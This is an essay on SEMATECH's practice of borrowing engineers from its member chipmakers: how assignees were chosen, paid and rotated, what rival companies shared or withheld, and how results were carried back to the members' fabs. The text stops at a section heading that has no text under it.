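# SEMATECH's assignee program and how member companies absorbed its results

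## What was SEMATECH, and why did it borrow engineers from its members?

SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") was a research consortium that 14 competing American companies founded in 1987 to improve how they made computer chips. The US Department of Defense paid about half of its early budget. SEMATECH developed and tested manufacturing methods and equipment in Austin, Texas, but it sold no chips, so its members had to apply the results in their own factories. More than half of its technical staff were assignees, employees whom the member companies lent to SEMATECH, usually for two years, and who were then expected to take what they had learned back to their employers.

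It is harder to establish how much knowledge the assignees brought back, and how much of it their employers used, than SEMATECH's reputation might suggest, because much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who had a stake in the answer. Anyone who wanted to place AI safety staff at competing AI developers to spread good practice among them would face the same problem.

### The loss of market share to Japan

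According to Webre's (1987) study for the Congressional Budget Office, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, the American share of world chip production fell from 75 percent in 1975 to 55 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from 15 to 40 percent. Most of the American loss was in memory chips. In the mid-1970s American firms made more than three-quarters of the dynamic random access memories (DRAMs, the standard working memory of computers) sold on the open market; ten years later they made less than a quarter. They kept a lead in microprocessors that Webre thought almost insurmountable, because tens of millions of machines already ran software written for American designs. In his view, American firms were better at designing chips than at manufacturing them.

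He also warned against blaming Japan for the whole slump of the mid-1980s. American production fell by 19.4 percent between 1984 and 1985, but world production fell by 13.2 percent, so about two-thirds of the American drop would have happened even if the American share of world production had stayed the same.

The Pentagon was worried about weapons that relied on advanced chips, so in December 1985 a senior defense official asked the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, to investigate. The Board's task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes and judged that Japanese companies led in 12, American companies led in 5, and the two were roughly level in 8. These counts appear in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the first of several reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. They reflect the judgment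 of 12 people, some of them from the semiconductor industry, which stood to gain from an alarming answer.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later described the gap between American and Japanese plants at a symposium whose proceedings appear in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003). American plants got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) through the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 percent through. With the same equipment, the Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers in a given time. Moore was summarizing industry benchmarks years later, so the figures are best taken as rough. But if the comparison on equal equipment is even approximately right, much of the Japanese advantage lay in how people ran the machines, which a company could not get by buying equipment.

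### What a fab does, and why it runs on tacit knowledge

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The process takes more than 100 steps. Workers heat the wafer in pure oxygen to grow a thin film on it, add a light-sensitive coating, and project a circuit pattern onto the coating through a mask, much like printing a photograph. Chemicals then eat away the areas the pattern leaves exposed, and workers implant foreign atoms there to change how the silicon conducts electricity. The cycle repeats until the wafer carries 8 to 20 patterned layers. Metal lines connect the parts, a machine tests each chip, and a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips.

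Chips are tested at the end of the process, so until then nobody knows for certain which of the hundreds on a wafer meet specifications. The percentage that do is the yield, and it largely determines what a good chip costs. GAO noted that a speck of dust or a worker's cosmetics can ruin production. When the yield drops, engineers have to work back from the failed chips to find which of a hundred steps went wrong. Manuals help, and so does having seen a similar failure on a similar machine. Such experience gives engineers tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down.

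There is some statistical support for the idea that such knowledge stays put. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, reported a steep learning curve in chip production, meaning that producers improve quickly as they accumulate experience, and estimated that most production knowledge remains inside the firm that gained it while a significant fraction spills over to others. (This is not quite a measurement of tacit knowledge. Know-how can also stay inside a firm because the firm guards it.)

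### The founders and their money

The industry's trade association set up a task force on the idea in September 1986. A start-up team began work in California the following March, and in August 1987 SEMATECH became a not-for-profit corporation in Delaware. The founding members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they held about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity. Their businesses differed. Intel made its money selling chips, while IBM, the largest American producer, made them for its own computers.

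In December 1987, Congress authorized the Department of Defense to take part. It appropriated $100 million for each of the first two fiscal years. The total budget came to about $200 million a year, less than the $250 million originally planned. By law, federal, state and local money together could cover no more than half of the research costs. By July 1989, SEMATECH had received about $143 million from its members and $142 million from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon research agency that oversaw the grant.

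Chipmakers paid dues of 1 percent of their semiconductor sales, including chips that one division of a company supplied to another. Under the 1987 plan, no single private source could supply more than 15 percent of total funding, a limit meant to stop any one company from dominating the rest. The minimum dues of $1 million a year kept small firms out. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) drew on interviews with executives of 10 chipmakers outside the consortium, most of whom said they had not joined mainly because they could not afford the minimum. A member's payments also generally determined how many engineers it could send to Austin.

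### What rivals can share, and what it takes to use it

Precompetitive research is work on common methods and tools that rivals agree to share because it does not decide which of them wins customers. Competing industrial bakeries, for example, might jointly pay for a better way to measure the moisture in flour while keeping their recipes secret. The abstract of a 1993 talk from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, *SEMATECH*, described SEMATECH as an arena for precompetitive research and development.

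Whether chip manufacturing belongs under that heading is debatable, because yield drives cost, and lower cost wins customers in memory chips. According to Webre, sharing was still attractive because companies had little reason to pay for better manufacturing on their own. He cited a study of market leadership in which the firm that first introduced an incrementally improved chip lost its lead about two-thirds of the time, while the inventor of a radically new one kept it in three-quarters of cases. Firms therefore put their money into new designs and, by industry estimates, spent only 10 to 15 percent of their research budgets on manufacturing technology.

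Technology transfer is the movement of methods, know-how or equipment from SEMATECH into a member company's own operations. For one of the bakeries, the arrival of a report is at most the start of this, and the transfer happens some months later, when a plant changes its oven settings because of the new moisture readings.

A company may fail to get that far because it lacks absorptive capacity, which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined in 1990 as the ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. This ability depends on what the company already knows. A bakery whose technician already logs the moisture of every batch can apply the new method quickly, while one that has never kept such records will hardly know what to do with it.

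The company may instead lack receptivity, which is the willingness and readiness of its people to use results from outside. In this case, the plant manager understands the moisture method but doesn't use it because the plant has always done things its own way. The first failure calls for training and the second for persuasion or orders from above, but an outsider who counts adopted methods will find none in either case.

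### Why lend people?

SEMATECH's charter barred it from making semiconductors for commercial sale, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its planners wanted a production line to prove that new techniques worked together, and they left full-scale manufacturing to the members. The consortium therefore had no products of its own to improve with its research, and it would fail if the members didn't use the results, however good they were.

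Members also could not expect to keep the results for themselves. Under the 1987 plan, other firms could license the technology after a delay, and equipment makers would build the advances into machines they sold to everybody. Members paid dues for a head start, which was valuable only to companies that used the results quickly.

Written reports alone were a poor way to transfer SEMATECH's results, because much of the knowledge needed to run a fab is tacit. In 1987 the planners intended to send members interim reports, followed by SEMATECH staff who would help at their plants. Assignees could also bring knowledge back to their own companies. An engineer from Motorola, for example, would help develop a process in Austin, learn the parts of it that nobody had written down, and return to a factory whose machines and people were already familiar. The engineer would add to the company's absorptive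 capacity, and colleagues might be more receptive to one of their own than to a visitor. GAO described good assignees as critical to SEMATECH's objectives because they would first develop the technology and then transfer it. This was how the program was meant to work, but GAO cautioned in 1989 that a meaningful assessment was at least another year away, because most assignees had not yet finished their terms.

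Before the scheme began, Webre asked whether any company would have a reason to send its best people. A member that gives up a first-rate engineer for two years alone loses that engineer's work, while 13 other companies share in whatever the engineer achieves. Moore, a founder of one of the companies that chose the assignees, recalled that the industry did, for the first time, put "quality people" into a partnership with government.

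### The change of 1989

Executives from several members and suppliers drew up the first research program in 1987. They planned to spend more than 80 percent of the budget inside SEMATECH, on building a fab and using it to demonstrate advanced manufacturing. DARPA had doubts, and before it released money in May 1988, it obtained a promise that at least 20 percent would go to outside research.

SEMATECH built its fab quickly but had difficulty using it to improve manufacturing. It borrowed one memory-chip process from AT&T and another from IBM to practice on. AT&T regarded its process as proprietary, so SEMATECH could not share the detailed process data with the other members, and they would have gained nothing from further work on its yield. According to Moore, some members thought they were paying for the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing.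 He said the consortium also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running at full volume, which it had left to its members.

An internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced fabs from American suppliers. Many of these suppliers were small, one-product firms, and so few orders threatened their survival. In 1989 SEMATECH and its members gave the suppliers priority. They cut funding for manufacturing methods and processes, and dropped work on testing, assembling and packaging finished chips. By 1991 about 48 percent of the budget supported outside research, mostly contracts with equipment and materials companies, and by 1992 SEMATECH's own fab was running at about 60 percent of capacity. GAO concluded that SEMATECH would have funded the suppliers sooner if it had assessed them properly at the outset, and that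 a less expensive fab might have been enough.

This changed what assignees brought back to their companies. Companies rely largely on people to pass on a better way of running a process, but much of the improvement in a better machine is built into it, and a company can buy one without having lent anyone to SEMATECH in Austin.

The results by 1992 are consistent with that difference but cannot prove it. SEMATECH was on schedule to demonstrate state-of-the-art chipmaking using only American equipment by the end of the year. VLSI Research, an independent firm that tracked the industry, said Japanese producers would still have lower costs per chip because their yields were higher.

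### From 1992 to 2015

Congress extended federal support beyond the planned five years, and the government paid about $850 million in all. The industry then decided not to ask for more, which Moore said surprised people in Washington. Foreign companies joined in 1996, and federal funding ended the next year. By then, American companies had regained much of their share of the chip market. Moore said SEMATECH had played a part in that, along with many other factors.

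*Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* records that SEMATECH announced a subsidiary for its international work, International SEMATECH, in April 1998, and that the two merged under the subsidiary's name at the beginning of January 2000. The consortium later moved its headquarters from Austin to Albany, New York. In January 2015 it notified the US antitrust authorities that five more companies had withdrawn, including Freescale, Motorola's former chip business. It ceased to operate as an independent consortium that year.

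## How did the assignee program choose, place and return engineers?

SEMATECH filled most of its technical jobs by asking the member companies for people. GAO described the procedure in 1989, after interviewing SEMATECH's managers and several senior assignees and reading the program's records. Suppose an engineer has worked at Motorola for six years on lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The steps this hypothetical engineer goes through come from GAO's account.

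### From a vacancy to a job in Austin

A SEMATECH manager who needed a lithography engineer first filled in a requisition giving the job's title and description and the education, experience and skills wanted. SEMATECH's management and its finance office had to approve it. SEMATECH recruited in groups during set windows, so the form then went to the member companies with other requisitions.

Member companies announced openings in Austin the way they announced their own vacancies, used screening panels, or asked their current assignees to suggest colleagues. GAO interviewed the senior assignees of four companies, which together had supplied about 44 percent of all assignees, and all four described some process for screening applicants. One company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to SEMATECH for an interview.

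If the engineer passed Motorola's screening, SEMATECH's managers read her resume and decided whether to interview her. Some of these managers were permanent employees and others were assignees, so her interviewer might well be on loan from Intel. After the interviews, the managers discussed where each applicant would fit best, so she could apply with one job in mind and end up in another. At its best, this process matched people closely to the work. For example, the three assignees who planned SEMATECH's own fab had all planned and built fabs before.

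SEMATECH's employment manager told GAO that it had rejected only a handful of applicants at this stage, and that about 10 percent had turned SEMATECH down. Some had a better offer from their own employer, some didn't want to move or had a spouse who didn't, and some had not understood what SEMATECH was for until they visited.

A low rejection rate could mean that the companies had already screened out weak candidates, or that SEMATECH had too many vacancies to be selective. The second explanation is hard to rule out for the first year. The full-time staff grew from 40 to 417 between January and December 1988, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report for the federal council that advised on the consortium.

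### The engineers SEMATECH wanted

SEMATECH looked for people with 5 to 10 years of directly related experience who were among the top 10 to 15 percent in their field. They also needed a reputation for good work and the ability to adapt to a consortium, where their colleagues would come from rival companies.

These were targets, and nobody seems to have measured how many assignees met them. The company that screened seven applicants for each one it sent chose about 14 percent of them, but this doesn't confirm that the targets were met. The figure covers only applicants at one company, and the best engineers may not have applied.

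Mayer had this worry. SEMATECH's senior officers told him they had no trouble recruiting people who were "among the best" in their home companies, but he still asked whether able people on fast career tracks would generally agree to spend two years away from the politics and opportunities of those companies. He thought part of the answer might lie in how the members evaluated and rewarded their staff. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer took a similar view. He told GAO that he expected to attract good people as long as engineers saw a post in Austin as good for their careers, and he thought they would judge this by the jobs that returned assignees got.

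GAO reported in 1992 that senior executives' involvement in SEMATECH had encouraged technical employees to apply. CSIS credits Robert Noyce and William Spencer, SEMATECH's successive chief executives, with cajoling member companies into sending their best people. It adds that members also had a selfish reason to send someone who could bring the results back to the company, because they wanted a full return on their dues.

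One senior assignee told GAO that his company looked for people with superior performance ratings, the technical respect of their peers, and enough flexibility to work in a consortium. It also wanted them to have been with the company long enough to have built a network there, generally about five years. He considered all of these qualities essential for technology transfer.

The network matters because the engineer needs other people's help to put what she has learned into use when she comes home. Suppose she has learned in Austin how to keep a stepper, the machine that projects the pattern onto the wafer, in alignment for longer. She has to persuade someone who runs steppers at a Motorola fab to try the method, and a manager has to release machine time and wafers for a trial. If the trial works, somebody has to change the plant's written procedure. An engineer who has worked with these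 people for five years knows whom to call, and they have more reason to trust her than they would a newcomer.

The network is also useful during the two years away, because colleagues at home can call her in Austin when they have a problem. CSIS also claims that senior assignees' prestige at home made them effective advocates for the results. This is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison with less prestigious assignees.

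The engineers with the best ratings and the widest networks are also the ones their managers most need, so the rest of the program's rules had to make it bearable for companies to part with them.

### Pay, places and the no-hire rule

Motorola would keep paying the engineer's salary while she was in Austin, and SEMATECH would reimburse it. She remained a Motorola employee, but her salary came out of SEMATECH's budget, which all the members and the government funded. Members and SEMATECH guarded the salary figures carefully, because a rival that knew what Motorola paid a good lithography engineer would know how much to offer her.

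Reimbursement meant that a company saved nothing on salaries by sending somebody cheaper, so it had one less reason to send a junior engineer. But sending a good engineer still meant losing that person's work for two years, which had worried Webre, and SEMATECH did not compensate companies for that loss.

The number of assignee places each company had roughly followed its dues. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts the maximum dues at $15 million a year, 15 times the minimum. In September 1989, companies had between 3 and 27 assignees each, a ratio of 9 to 1. By March 1991 the range was 2 to 38, or 19 to 1, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991).

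Tying places to dues left small members with very few assignees to carry results home, though it seems fair that companies that paid more could send more people. SEMATECH had 54 active projects at the beginning of 1991. A company with two assignees in Austin could have had people working on only a few of them, while a company with 38 could have had someone on most. Small firms that stayed out because of the dues had no assignees at all. Irwin and Klenow report that executives of such firms, Cypress Semiconductor among them, also said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin.

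Dues also depended on a company's sales, not on how many people it sent, so a member that left some of its places empty would still have helped pay for its rivals' engineers. This gave members a reason to fill their places, but not necessarily with good engineers.

Under the no-hire rule, SEMATECH would not hire an assignee permanently unless the member company agreed. Without this rule, a company such as Motorola would have had to expect SEMATECH to try to keep its best engineers, so it would have had reason to send people it didn't mind losing. An engineer who stayed in Austin would also not bring what she had learned back to her company. GAO gave both reasons, and noted that SEMATECH had asked another semiconductor research consortium what it had learned from managing assignees.

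The rule let the member block hiring by only one employer. An assignee could still resign and go elsewhere, and some of the early ones did leave their companies. Each member had also signed a participation agreement that covered proprietary information and the ownership of inventions, and required two years' notice before withdrawing. A normal assignment also lasted two years, so an engineer who had just arrived when her company gave notice could still finish her term.

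### The jobs that went to permanent employees

SEMATECH normally gave posts in finance, law, communications, supplier relations and human resources to permanent employees. Its chief administrative officer told GAO that these posts had little or no role in technology transfer. A lawyer returning to Motorola after two years, for example, would not bring back knowledge that its fabs could use.

A second argument for keeping the finance posts permanent was that most assignees, according to CSIS, had technical backgrounds and little experience of forecasting costs, running project budgets or fitting projects into an overall plan. Permanent staff could supply some of that experience.

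Supplier relations fits the explanation less well. In 1989 SEMATECH was turning toward the equipment suppliers and wanted its members to work more closely with them, so someone who had spent two years learning how to do that would have had something to take home. The split was not absolute, however, since 16 of the 197 assignees in Austin in September 1989 worked outside the operating divisions, which did the technical work.

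### How many assignees there were

SEMATECH's management aimed for assignees to make up half of the technical staff. The available counts are all above half, though they do not all cover the same group of jobs.

| Date | Assignees | Out of | Share | Per company | Length of stay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | 181 | about 355 positions in the operating divisions (calculated from the share) | 51% | 3 to 27 | typically 2 years | GAO |
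| March 1991 | 212 | 336 management and technical staff in the operating divisions | 63% (calculated) | 2 to 38 | typically 2 years | GAO |
| 1992 | not given | technical staff | about 60% | not given | typically 2 years | GAO |
| Published 1996 | about 220 | 400 technical staff | 55% (calculated) | not given | 6 to 30 months | Irwin and Klenow |

This part of Irwin and Klenow's paper draws heavily on an article that William Spencer wrote with an economist while running SEMATECH. CSIS gives the same figure of roughly 220 assignees and the same range of stays as the paper, so both sources probably got these numbers from SEMATECH and should not count as independent confirmation.

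The share was high partly because it covered only technical jobs. CSIS puts SEMATECH's whole staff in the early years at 650 to 700, so assignees made up about a third of it. SEMATECH had intended a much larger share. Mayer described a plan for 650 full-time staff by December 1989, with 400 assignees on two-year terms, 200 permanent employees, and contract workers making up the rest. In September 1989 SEMATECH had about half of the planned assignees, and none of the later counts comes close to 400.

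SEMATECH seems to have reached its planned size without borrowing as many engineers as planned. Members may have been less willing to part with people than the planners had hoped. Another possible reason is the 1989 change of program, which moved work out of Austin and into contracts with suppliers, leaving fewer technical jobs to fill. The staffing counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

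### What GAO found in 20 personnel files

GAO tried to check the assignees' quality itself by picking 20 at random and looking in their personnel files for the forms SEMATECH's managers had filled in after the interviews. Interviewers used the form to rate each applicant as outstanding, acceptable, unacceptable, or not appropriate for the job.

Ten of the 20 files had at least one "outstanding" rating. Six had no "outstanding" rating but at least one "acceptable", and five of those six people had joined in late 1988 or January 1989, when the staff was growing fastest. The other four files contained no rating form because SEMATECH had hired those people before it began keeping the forms.

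SEMATECH may have lowered its standards when it was in a hurry. One senior assignee told GAO that his company's screening had improved since then, as the programs became clearer and the company learned more about the jobs. But a large share of all the assignees must have arrived during the same rush, and GAO did not give hiring dates for the ten with outstanding ratings. If most of those ten also joined then, the five weaker ones are not evidence that standards fell.

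The ratings have other limits. An applicant who impressed one interviewer but not three others would still be in the top group. GAO looked only at people who had been accepted, so it could not compare them with applicants SEMATECH had rejected. Interviewers also gave the ratings before the assignments began, so GAO could not use them to judge how well people later worked or whether anyone at their home companies used what they had learned.

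The effects of any lapse in the early hiring could have outlasted the rush. The senior assignee whose company screened seven to one thought it important to start with very good people because they would attract others like them, and presumably weaker hires would also have attracted people like themselves.

Two years later GAO asked seven members of the Executive Technical Advisory Board, the senior technical executives from the member companies who reviewed SEMATECH's projects. Five rated the quality of the assignees as "high" or "very high" for the work they had to do. The other two would judge only the assignees from their own companies, whom they rated "high". These executives knew the work well, but their companies had chosen the assignees, and GAO had picked the executives partly because they were available. Together with the 20 files, their answers make it unlikely that members used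 SEMATECH to offload engineers they didn't want, but fall well short of showing that the assignees came from the top 10 to 15 percent of their field.

### Two years, then home

At the end of the term the engineer would go back to Motorola, and another assignee could take her place. By June 1989, 41 assignees had left SEMATECH, but only 12 of them had finished their assignments and returned to their companies. Three had gone home early because they did not fit in, a rough indication of how often selection failed outright. Returns then increased, and GAO counted 79 assignees who returned to their companies between June 1990 and mid-May 1991, more than a third of the number serving in March 1991.

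Shorter terms let more assignees take knowledge back to their companies each year. If SEMATECH has 200 places for assignees and each stays four years, 50 people return each year. With two-year terms the number is 100, and with one-year terms it is 200. A shorter term also helps an engineer keep the network that made her worth choosing, because fewer of her old colleagues will have moved on by the time she returns.

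Each new assignee, however, needs time to become useful. If that takes six months, a figure used here only for illustration, one place yields 42 useful months over four years when one person fills it, 36 when two people fill it in turn, and 24 when four do. Shortening terms from four years to two therefore doubles the number of people who carry results back to their companies and reduces useful work by a seventh. Shortening them to one year doubles that number again but reduces the remaining useful work by a third. On these assumptions two years is a sensible compromise, though a longer settling-in period would favor longer terms.

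Two-year assignments seem rather short compared with the research schedule. SEMATECH began the second phase of its research in April 1989 and aimed to make chips with circuit lines half a micron wide by the end of 1991. An engineer who arrived at the start of that phase would have left about eight months before the target date.

The assignees who arrived in 1988 had less to take back. One executive told GAO that SEMATECH had spent its first year defining its program, its second establishing an organization and a focus, and only its third developing the program. Most projects were due to finish in late 1991 or 1992. Many of the first assignees must have gone home with experience of starting a consortium and with half-finished projects, and it is doubtful that a fab could use much of either. Members could keep consulting whoever was in Austin at the time, so the first assignees were not their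 only source of results. But judgments of the program based on this first group should allow for how few results existed when they left.

SEMATECH itself also lost knowledge when assignees rotated out. CSIS quotes one account that "most of the technical mainstream were assignees." If that is right, the people who understood the projects best kept leaving, and the no-hire rule made it hard to keep even the most useful of them. There were also fewer permanent colleagues to remember what they had done. If GAO's counts for 1989 and 1991 cover the same kinds of jobs, the operating divisions went from about 174 permanent employees to 124 while the number of assignees rose.

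From 1990, SEMATECH kept a master list of every project's objectives, approach and milestones. GAO described it as a tool for monitoring progress, but a newcomer could also have used it to find out where a project stood. It would have been less help in replacing the tacit knowledge that a departing engineer took with them.

According to CSIS, a number of assignees also argued for pet projects from their home companies that had little or nothing to do with SEMATECH's research strategy. SEMATECH eventually set up an investment council, with open rules for awarding contracts, to stop managers from competing to control the money. Permanent employees can have pet projects too, but a program that replaces its engineers every two years will have to keep turning down new ones.

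The seven executives told GAO that the mix of assignees and permanent employees seemed appropriate. They were well placed to judge what their companies gained when an engineer returned, but the project she left in Austin bore most of the loss, and its manager might have answered differently.

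## What did engineers from rival companies share, and what did they hold back?

Engineers on loan to SEMATECH worked alongside people from rival companies. Any one company could reasonably tell its engineers to listen and say nothing, which was the safest instruction it could give. But if all 14 companies had done so and their engineers had obeyed, the engineers would have learned nothing from one another.

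### Designs, recipes and machines

SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from considering how individual members developed, priced or marketed their chips. Mayer wrote in 1989 that its only product would be generic technology, meaning knowledge of how to make chips, not designs for particular chips. He thought SEMATECH's goals suited a consortium because they were far enough from finished products for rivals to cooperate, yet close enough that the results would arrive while they were still commercially useful.

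Under this arrangement, chip designs were clearly private, and equipment performance was almost as clearly something to share. Two rivals that own the same model of etching machine both benefit from knowing which part fails first, and sharing that information reveals little about their chips. Process recipes, the sequences of temperatures, gases and timings a company uses to make a type of chip, were harder to classify. They were manufacturing knowledge, which was SEMATECH's subject, but they also had a large effect on yield and therefore on the cost of the company's chips.

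The two processes that SEMATECH borrowed to practice on suggest how much members were willing to share. IBM's was for a four-megabit DRAM, and AT&T's was for a 64-kilobit static memory chip (a faster kind that stores less). According to Mayer, four-megabit chips were the latest generation in factory production, and IBM was already testing 16-megabit chips in the laboratory and designing 64-megabit ones. The most advanced static memories held about 256 kilobits, four times as much as AT&T's. So IBM lent a current process but not its next two, while AT&T lent one that was less advanced, judging by storage, and still wouldn't let the other members see the detailed data. Storage is only a rough measure, though. A process for static memory can also make many other kinds of chip, which may be why AT&T guarded it.

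This reluctance was the main reason SEMATECH changed direction in 1989, according to Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (1998). Chipmakers would not share with one another the process technologies their market success depended on, so the consortium turned to projects between chipmakers and their suppliers. GAO had attributed the change to the suppliers' loss of orders.

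Both accounts could be right. The suppliers' troubles gave SEMATECH an urgent task, and since members were already withholding their best processes, they lost little when it cut back the process work. Ham and her colleagues wrote almost ten years later, with help from William Spencer, who had run SEMATECH. GAO wrote closer to the events but relied on what SEMATECH and its members told it, and a company talking to a federal auditor might rather discuss weak suppliers than its own secrecy.

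### What members could share about equipment

After 1989 the engineers could discuss equipment, which was a safer subject. GAO reported that SEMATECH developed common methods for evaluating, improving and qualifying equipment, and that members came to see the value of reliable machines and of statistical methods for tracing lost yield. SEMATECH also produced a cost-of-ownership model, which estimates a machine's lifetime cost per good wafer processed.

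In an invented example, a machine costs $2 million to buy and run and processes 400,000 wafers in its lifetime, of which 95 percent are good. Each good wafer then costs about $5.26. A machine that costs $1.6 million over its life, but breaks down so often that it processes only 280,000 wafers, costs about $6.02 per good wafer at the same yield. Rivals can agree on the formula and compare machines with it, and each can still apply it to its own volumes and yields without disclosing them.

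Members also compared their factories through what CSIS calls blind benchmarking. They pooled about 50 performance measures, and each company could identify only its own results. One member discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other and used the data to get a lower rate. Others discovered that they were behind their competitors. Because the results were anonymous, however, a company that found its yield was poor did not learn what the best performer was doing differently or whom to ask.

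The new program also raised worries about leaks. Chipmakers had traditionally avoided close ties with suppliers, in part to protect their circuit designs. In June 1990 the members approved guidelines to share more of their plans with key suppliers, along with more information about how the suppliers' machines performed in working fabs. GAO later interviewed executives from 26 suppliers, and 23 of them said relations with the members had improved.

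But suppliers also competed with each other, and a company that brought a half-finished machine to Austin risked exposing it to rivals. Ham and colleagues describe how SEMATECH responded by moving most equipment projects to the suppliers' own plants and generally letting suppliers own the resulting intellectual property. This protected the suppliers but presumably meant that engineers from rival chipmakers did less of their joint work in one place.

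### The National Cooperative Research Act

Engineers from competing companies had legal as well as commercial reasons to be guarded. American antitrust law punishes competitors who collude, and a private party that wins an antitrust suit can normally collect three times its losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced the risk for joint research. It required courts to weigh a research venture's effects on competition rather than treat the venture as illegal in itself. It also limited damages to actual losses if the venture had notified the federal antitrust authorities of its members and purpose.

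The Act did not protect exchanges about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the research did not reasonably require, so SEMATECH's ban on discussing members' pricing and marketing closely followed the law. Blind benchmarking may also have helped members comply, since some of the figures they compared were costs.

Moore recalled at the National Research Council symposium that antitrust concerns had kept chipmakers from talking effectively about their work, except at certain conferences. Once the law let them discuss matters related to SEMATECH, he said, they benefited greatly, though he thought the benefit was hard to quantify. The Act was also widely used outside the chip industry, and Ham and colleagues count more than 575 consortia registered under it by the end of 1995.

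### Who owned an invention, and who could use it

*Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator* (Dunn, 1997) describes the patent rules in the members' participation agreement, as explained by SEMATECH's general counsel. Ownership generally followed inventorship, so an assignee's employer owned whatever the assignee invented. Every other member received a royalty-free license to use it.

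If an assignee from Advanced Micro Devices invented a better way to tell when an etching step had finished, AMD owned the patent, and other members such as Intel and Motorola could use the method without paying. AMD could license it to a company outside SEMATECH and keep the money, but it couldn't sell an exclusive license that shut other members out. If a permanent employee invented it, SEMATECH owned it, and the board had to approve any license to an outsider. The Defense Department could use SEMATECH's technology on the same terms as a member and pass it to contractors for defense work, but not for wider commercial use.

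Under these terms, a company kept ownership of its engineer's ideas when it lent her to SEMATECH, but a patent from Austin gave it no advantage over the other members. A company with an engineer close to a major invention therefore had good reason to keep her at home until she had made it. Many of the patents did cover modest, easily applied improvements to existing processes, such as a polishing machine that varies the pressure on its pad so that slurry can flow between the pad and the wafer. But a program to improve existing equipment would have produced patents like that under almost any rules.

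SEMATECH had about 70 patents by the beginning of 1997 and filed for about 15 a year. It had used them only defensively, to keep others from blocking its and its members' use of technology they had developed or paid for. In deciding whether to file, it considered, among other things, whether it could detect somebody else's use of the invention. Use of a process recipe is hard to detect, because a finished chip may not show how its maker timed a step inside the fab. A patent also publishes the method, so secrecy protects many recipes better. This helps explain how companies could agree to generous licensing terms in Austin while refusing to open their process data.

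### The year's head start on equipment

At first, members also had a year of exclusive access to equipment that SEMATECH had helped suppliers develop. Mayer reported that chipmakers considered even a six-month lead in production substantial, so a full year would have been valuable to a company that could install the machines quickly.

Suppliers bore the cost of the exclusivity. Moore noted that a one-product firm often lasted about as long as the industry needed its machine. A year without sales outside SEMATECH could take up much of that time. SEMATECH, which was by then trying to keep these firms in business, relaxed the exclusivity in 1991.

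The members thereby gave up part of what their dues had bought. The president of VLSI Research warned GAO that nonmembers would benefit without paying unless SEMATECH gave its members specific competitive benefits. Such free riding was still limited in 1992, when executives of 10 nonmember chipmakers said they had generally received little or no benefit, although a year was hardly long enough for new machines to spread.

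### The same secrets?

Several members told GAO that one of SEMATECH's most important contributions was giving them a place to discuss manufacturing problems. In many cases they found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and running into similar problems. The discussions gave them a better idea of what was causing the problems and which fixes had worked. Moore described the same discovery, and said companies' own research became more efficient because they duplicated less work and pursued fewer unproductive approaches.

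Browning and Shetler (2000), in *Sematech: Saving the US Semiconductor Industry*, quote the lesson that the companies' secrets from each other "were basically the same secrets." They say that about 85 percent of the information turned out to be generic and 15 percent proprietary.

It is unclear what the 85 percent is a percentage of. Counting topics, documents or process steps could give different figures, and the remaining 15 percent might contain most of the commercial value.

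Companies could compare only the secrets they disclosed, and they would naturally have disclosed the ones they thought least valuable. GAO's wording, "in many cases," is therefore more reliable than the claim that the secrets were all the same. The overlap they found still matters, because each company had been spending money to guard and rediscover things its rivals already knew.

### Why companies gave more than they had to

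*Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) is the most detailed study of how this cooperation developed. The researchers, from the University of Texas, observed work at SEMATECH, interviewed people and read its records. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers sort their material into categories and build an explanation from them instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

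Their three categories follow the consortium's history fairly closely. SEMATECH began in disorder, with no agreement on its purpose. A "moral community" then developed, in which people and companies contributed to the industry without expecting an immediate or specific return. Finally, new practices and norms gave the cooperation a more lasting structure, both inside SEMATECH and in the wider industry.

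According to CSIS, which draws on Browning and Shetler's book, SEMATECH had major internal conflicts in its first years as companies with different cultures and goals clashed, and three of the 14 founding members eventually left. Browning told MIT Technology Review (2011) that Robert Noyce's egalitarian way of running SEMATECH caused some of the early confusion, but also kept bureaucracy down and encouraged people to experiment.

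The study uses the idea of a moral community to explain why engineers did more than listen. Suppose a Motorola engineer explains how her plant fixed a contamination problem and asks for nothing in return. A National Semiconductor engineer whose plant benefits feels some obligation, more to the group than to her, and shares more when someone from Intel has a problem. After enough of these exchanges, people expect one another to help, and a company that only listens begins to stand out. CSIS reports that assignees typically brought their companies' best practices with them, and that SEMATECH adopted many of those practices.

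Much of this behavior would also make sense for a purely self-interested company. The same companies met repeatedly for years, so an engineer who shared something could expect to need help soon, and a reputation for hoarding would have been damaging. Generosity is hard to distinguish from long-term self-interest in interviews, because people tend to describe both as generosity. The study also covers only one consortium, which survived.

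### A common rival, the rules, or the work itself

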